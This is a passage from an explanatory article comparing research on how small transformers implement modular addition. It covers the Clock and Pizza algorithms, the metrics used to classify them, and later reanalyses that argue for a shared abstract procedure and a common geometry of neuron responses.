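Removing circles also produced the errors expected from each algorithm. With one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between the inputs. With three, it got 91.4% right. The Clock network still got every sum right with three circles, and with only one, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

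### Sorting the trained networks

Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers to see when each algorithm appears, varying the attention rate from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). They also varied network width, and kept only runs that added every validation pair correctly.

Zhong and colleagues gave neither name to most of the successful networks, because they first removed those whose embeddings were not circular enough. The cutoff was 99.5% on a measure of how closely the four main directions of the embeddings follow waves. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks passed, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That is hard to reconcile with these percentages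 unless the excluded networks contain distorted circles.

The cutoffs for the two names also vary within the study. In the text, distance irrelevance is typically 0 to 0.4 for Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for Clock. On the plots, the Pizza side is below 0.6 for distance irrelevance and above 98% for gradient symmetricity. A network with a distance irrelevance of 0.5 is therefore a Clock by the ranges in the text but on the Pizza side of the plots. If the metrics disagree, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of Pizza and high gradient symmetricity as a reason to rule out Clock, so a network that is high on both is neither Pizza nor Clock.

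Networks with low attention rates mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with high rates mostly learned the Clock algorithm. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock, perhaps because width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. Zhong and colleagues call the change a sharp phase transition in their summary, but later describe it as continuous and infer that a single network may combine both algorithms, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. They drew the boundary using logistic regression, which produces a line whether the change is sharp or gradual.

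Architecture did not fully determine the label. After several attempts, a very wide network with ordinary attention was a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. The label may also depend on when someone examines the network, because a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in the training of an ordinary-attention network and then gradually faded. Zhong and colleagues did not divide that run into a Pizza phase and a Clock phase, and the fade would have given them no obvious training step at which to place the boundary.

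"The Clock and the Pizza" concluded that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights can lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm from the same data. This challenged the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar mechanisms.

### One abstract procedure

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, defend universality by describing the networks more abstractly. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, and 10 is the only number in that range that belongs to both groups.

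This doesn't work directly for p = 59, because 59 is prime and cannot be split into smaller moduli. McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version, in which each group contains numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. Take a neuron with frequency 12 that responds most strongly when the answer is 20. Since 5 × 12 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59, a step of 5 moves only 1/59 of the way around its circle. The neuron therefore also responds strongly to 15 and 25, and a little less to 10 and 30. If a neuron with frequency 20 also responds most strongly to 20, the nearest numbers on its circle are 3 apart, so its group includes 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26. Only 20 is in both groups. Real neurons respond to much broader groups, and more weakly toward the edges, so the network adds up their responses instead of comparing lists.

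The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all followed this pattern. McCracken and colleagues also replaced the neurons' responses with fitted waves and found that the networks stayed accurate over a wide range of training settings, although transformers needed a more complicated wave after the first layer. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact groups.

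This is good evidence that the networks share a strategy, but it does not undermine the original distinction between Clock and Pizza. Both formulas already combine waves of several frequencies, so both fit the template almost by construction. McCracken and colleagues accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can carry out their procedure. They compare the procedure to a standard method for searching a graph, which is the same method whether the programmer stores the data in a queue or a linked list.

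Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Zhong and colleagues use it for what a network does with a single circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network.

### A difference in phase angle

Some members of the same group then challenged the distinction at the level of the circles themselves. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues model a first-layer neuron's input as the sum of two waves,

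cos(A + φ₁) + cos(B + φ₂),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are phase angles, the amounts by which the waves are shifted. If the two phase angles are equal, this becomes

2 cos((A − B)/2) × cos((A + B)/2 + φ₁).

The first factor makes Pizza scores depend on the difference between the inputs. On the 12-hour clock, it is zero for 10 and 4, whatever the phase angle. But if φ₂ is 180° larger than φ₁, the corresponding factor has its greatest magnitude for that pair. A network whose neurons have many different gaps between φ₁ and φ₂ can therefore respond about equally well to all input differences.

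Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that, under this model, the responses of neurons with the same frequency can form only two shapes. If the phase angles match, the responses form a disc, as in Pizza. If the angles are independent, they form a torus, the surface of a ring. The model's assumptions rule out the single circle that Clock should produce after attention. A torus can also support correct addition. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with independent phase angles adds correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

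The most direct evidence comes from the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues released. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the neurons of one frequency in each network and found a disc, the shape expected of a Pizza, even in the network labeled Clock. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

They also trained 703 networks of each of four types. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention. MLP-Add adds the embeddings, which forces the phase angles to match, and MLP-Concat keeps them separate, which leaves the angles free. MLP-Add had high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, and MLP-Concat had the reverse. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the metrics only measure whether the phase angles differ.

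For this comparison, they calculated gradient symmetricity from all 59³ = 205,379 triples instead of a sample of 100. This removed some noise but probably didn't cause the new conclusion. A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 100 random triples is at most about 0.1, far less than the gap between the two original examples. Distance irrelevance never depended on the sample, because its definition covers every pair of inputs.

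### How close the two transformers are

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the types using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero if they are identical. The first three rows of the table describe individual neurons, and the last two describe whole networks.

| Measurement | Constant vs. ordinary attention | MLP-Add vs. constant attention | MLP-Add vs. MLP-Concat |
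|---|---|---|---|
| Input pair with the strongest response | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.289 |
| Center of the response | 0.021 | 0.058 | 0.261 |
| Distance of the strongest response from a = b | 0.071 | 0.303 | 0.951 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.211 | 0.774 | 1.250 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.773 | 1.276 | 1.383 |

The two transformers are the closest pair in every row. For the first four measurements, the distance between them is 7% to 17% of the distance between the two networks without attention. For gradient symmetricity, it is 56%. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that the transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics", although they rate the difference between them as very strong or extremely strong in their tables. All the differences are statistically significant, as even trivial ones would be with thousands of sampled values.

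The last row also weakens the claim that the metrics reflect only phase angles. If gradient symmetricity depended only on phase angles, two types with nearly the same phase angles should have nearly the same values. One possible explanation is that gradients pass through the attention layer, so the metric may reflect both how a network uses attention and where its neurons respond. Another is that the discrepancy depends on how much the values vary within each type, so a small but consistent shift could look large.

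The comparison also groups networks by architecture, whereas Zhong and colleagues labelled them by metric. They had already found a network with ordinary attention that used the Pizza algorithm, so some overlap between the two architectures does not contradict their account. The discs in the released networks are a stronger challenge, because Zhong and colleagues had labelled those networks themselves.

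Counting holes in the shapes gave a similar result but involved some visual judgment. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop and a torus has two. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs. The software also reported discs among the final scores, where the theory predicts a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked some of these discs by hand and found that the software had missed a small hole in each.

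### Same or different at which level

Some low-level differences remain even in this account. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few first-layer neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention also respond to a wave in a + b, the quantity that Clock calculates. They describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak to make all the neurons behave this way. The ordinary transformer therefore seems to be mostly Pizza-like with a small Clock-like contribution. This fits the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues suspected better than it fits two separate kinds. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a summary of both reanalyses, calls Clock and Pizza different parameterizations.

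McCracken and colleagues relate the dispute to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and how its parts carry out that procedure. They place the solution the networks share at the first level, but any two networks that add correctly are the same at that level, whatever happens inside them. Their claim is more informative at the second level, because the networks could have used something other than a few waves.

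Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two explanations as equivalent at a chosen level of abstraction if every network that implements one also implements the other. They argue that equivalence makes sense only relative to such a level. They tested a measure of equivalence on transformers programmed to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programmed methods sorted the list and two counted its entries. Different sorting methods had an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting. A graded measure like this could describe how similar Clock and Pizza are without requiring a choice between "same" and "different".

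In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed, and found that several algorithms could match the same network. A good fit to the Clock formula therefore does not rule out other explanations.

Sager and colleagues applied the original test in November 2026 to networks trained with different learning rules, using 0.6 as the cutoff for distance irrelevance. Every network scored above 0.97, and they concluded that none used the Pizza algorithm. That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that the networks used the Clock algorithm. The networks had no attention and received the two inputs side by side, like MLP-Concat, so independent phase angles would also explain the high values. Zhong and colleagues had seen very high values in a similar network in 2023. Its pattern of scores resembled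 Clock's but differed from it, and they left it for later study.

Sager and colleagues distinguish the algorithm, which they consider the same in all their networks, from the circuit that carries it out. The circuit used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer with the standard learning rule, and about 254 when they equalized the strength of the learning signal across neurons. The larger circuits tolerated losing neurons better, but the smaller ones learned subtraction about twice as fast.
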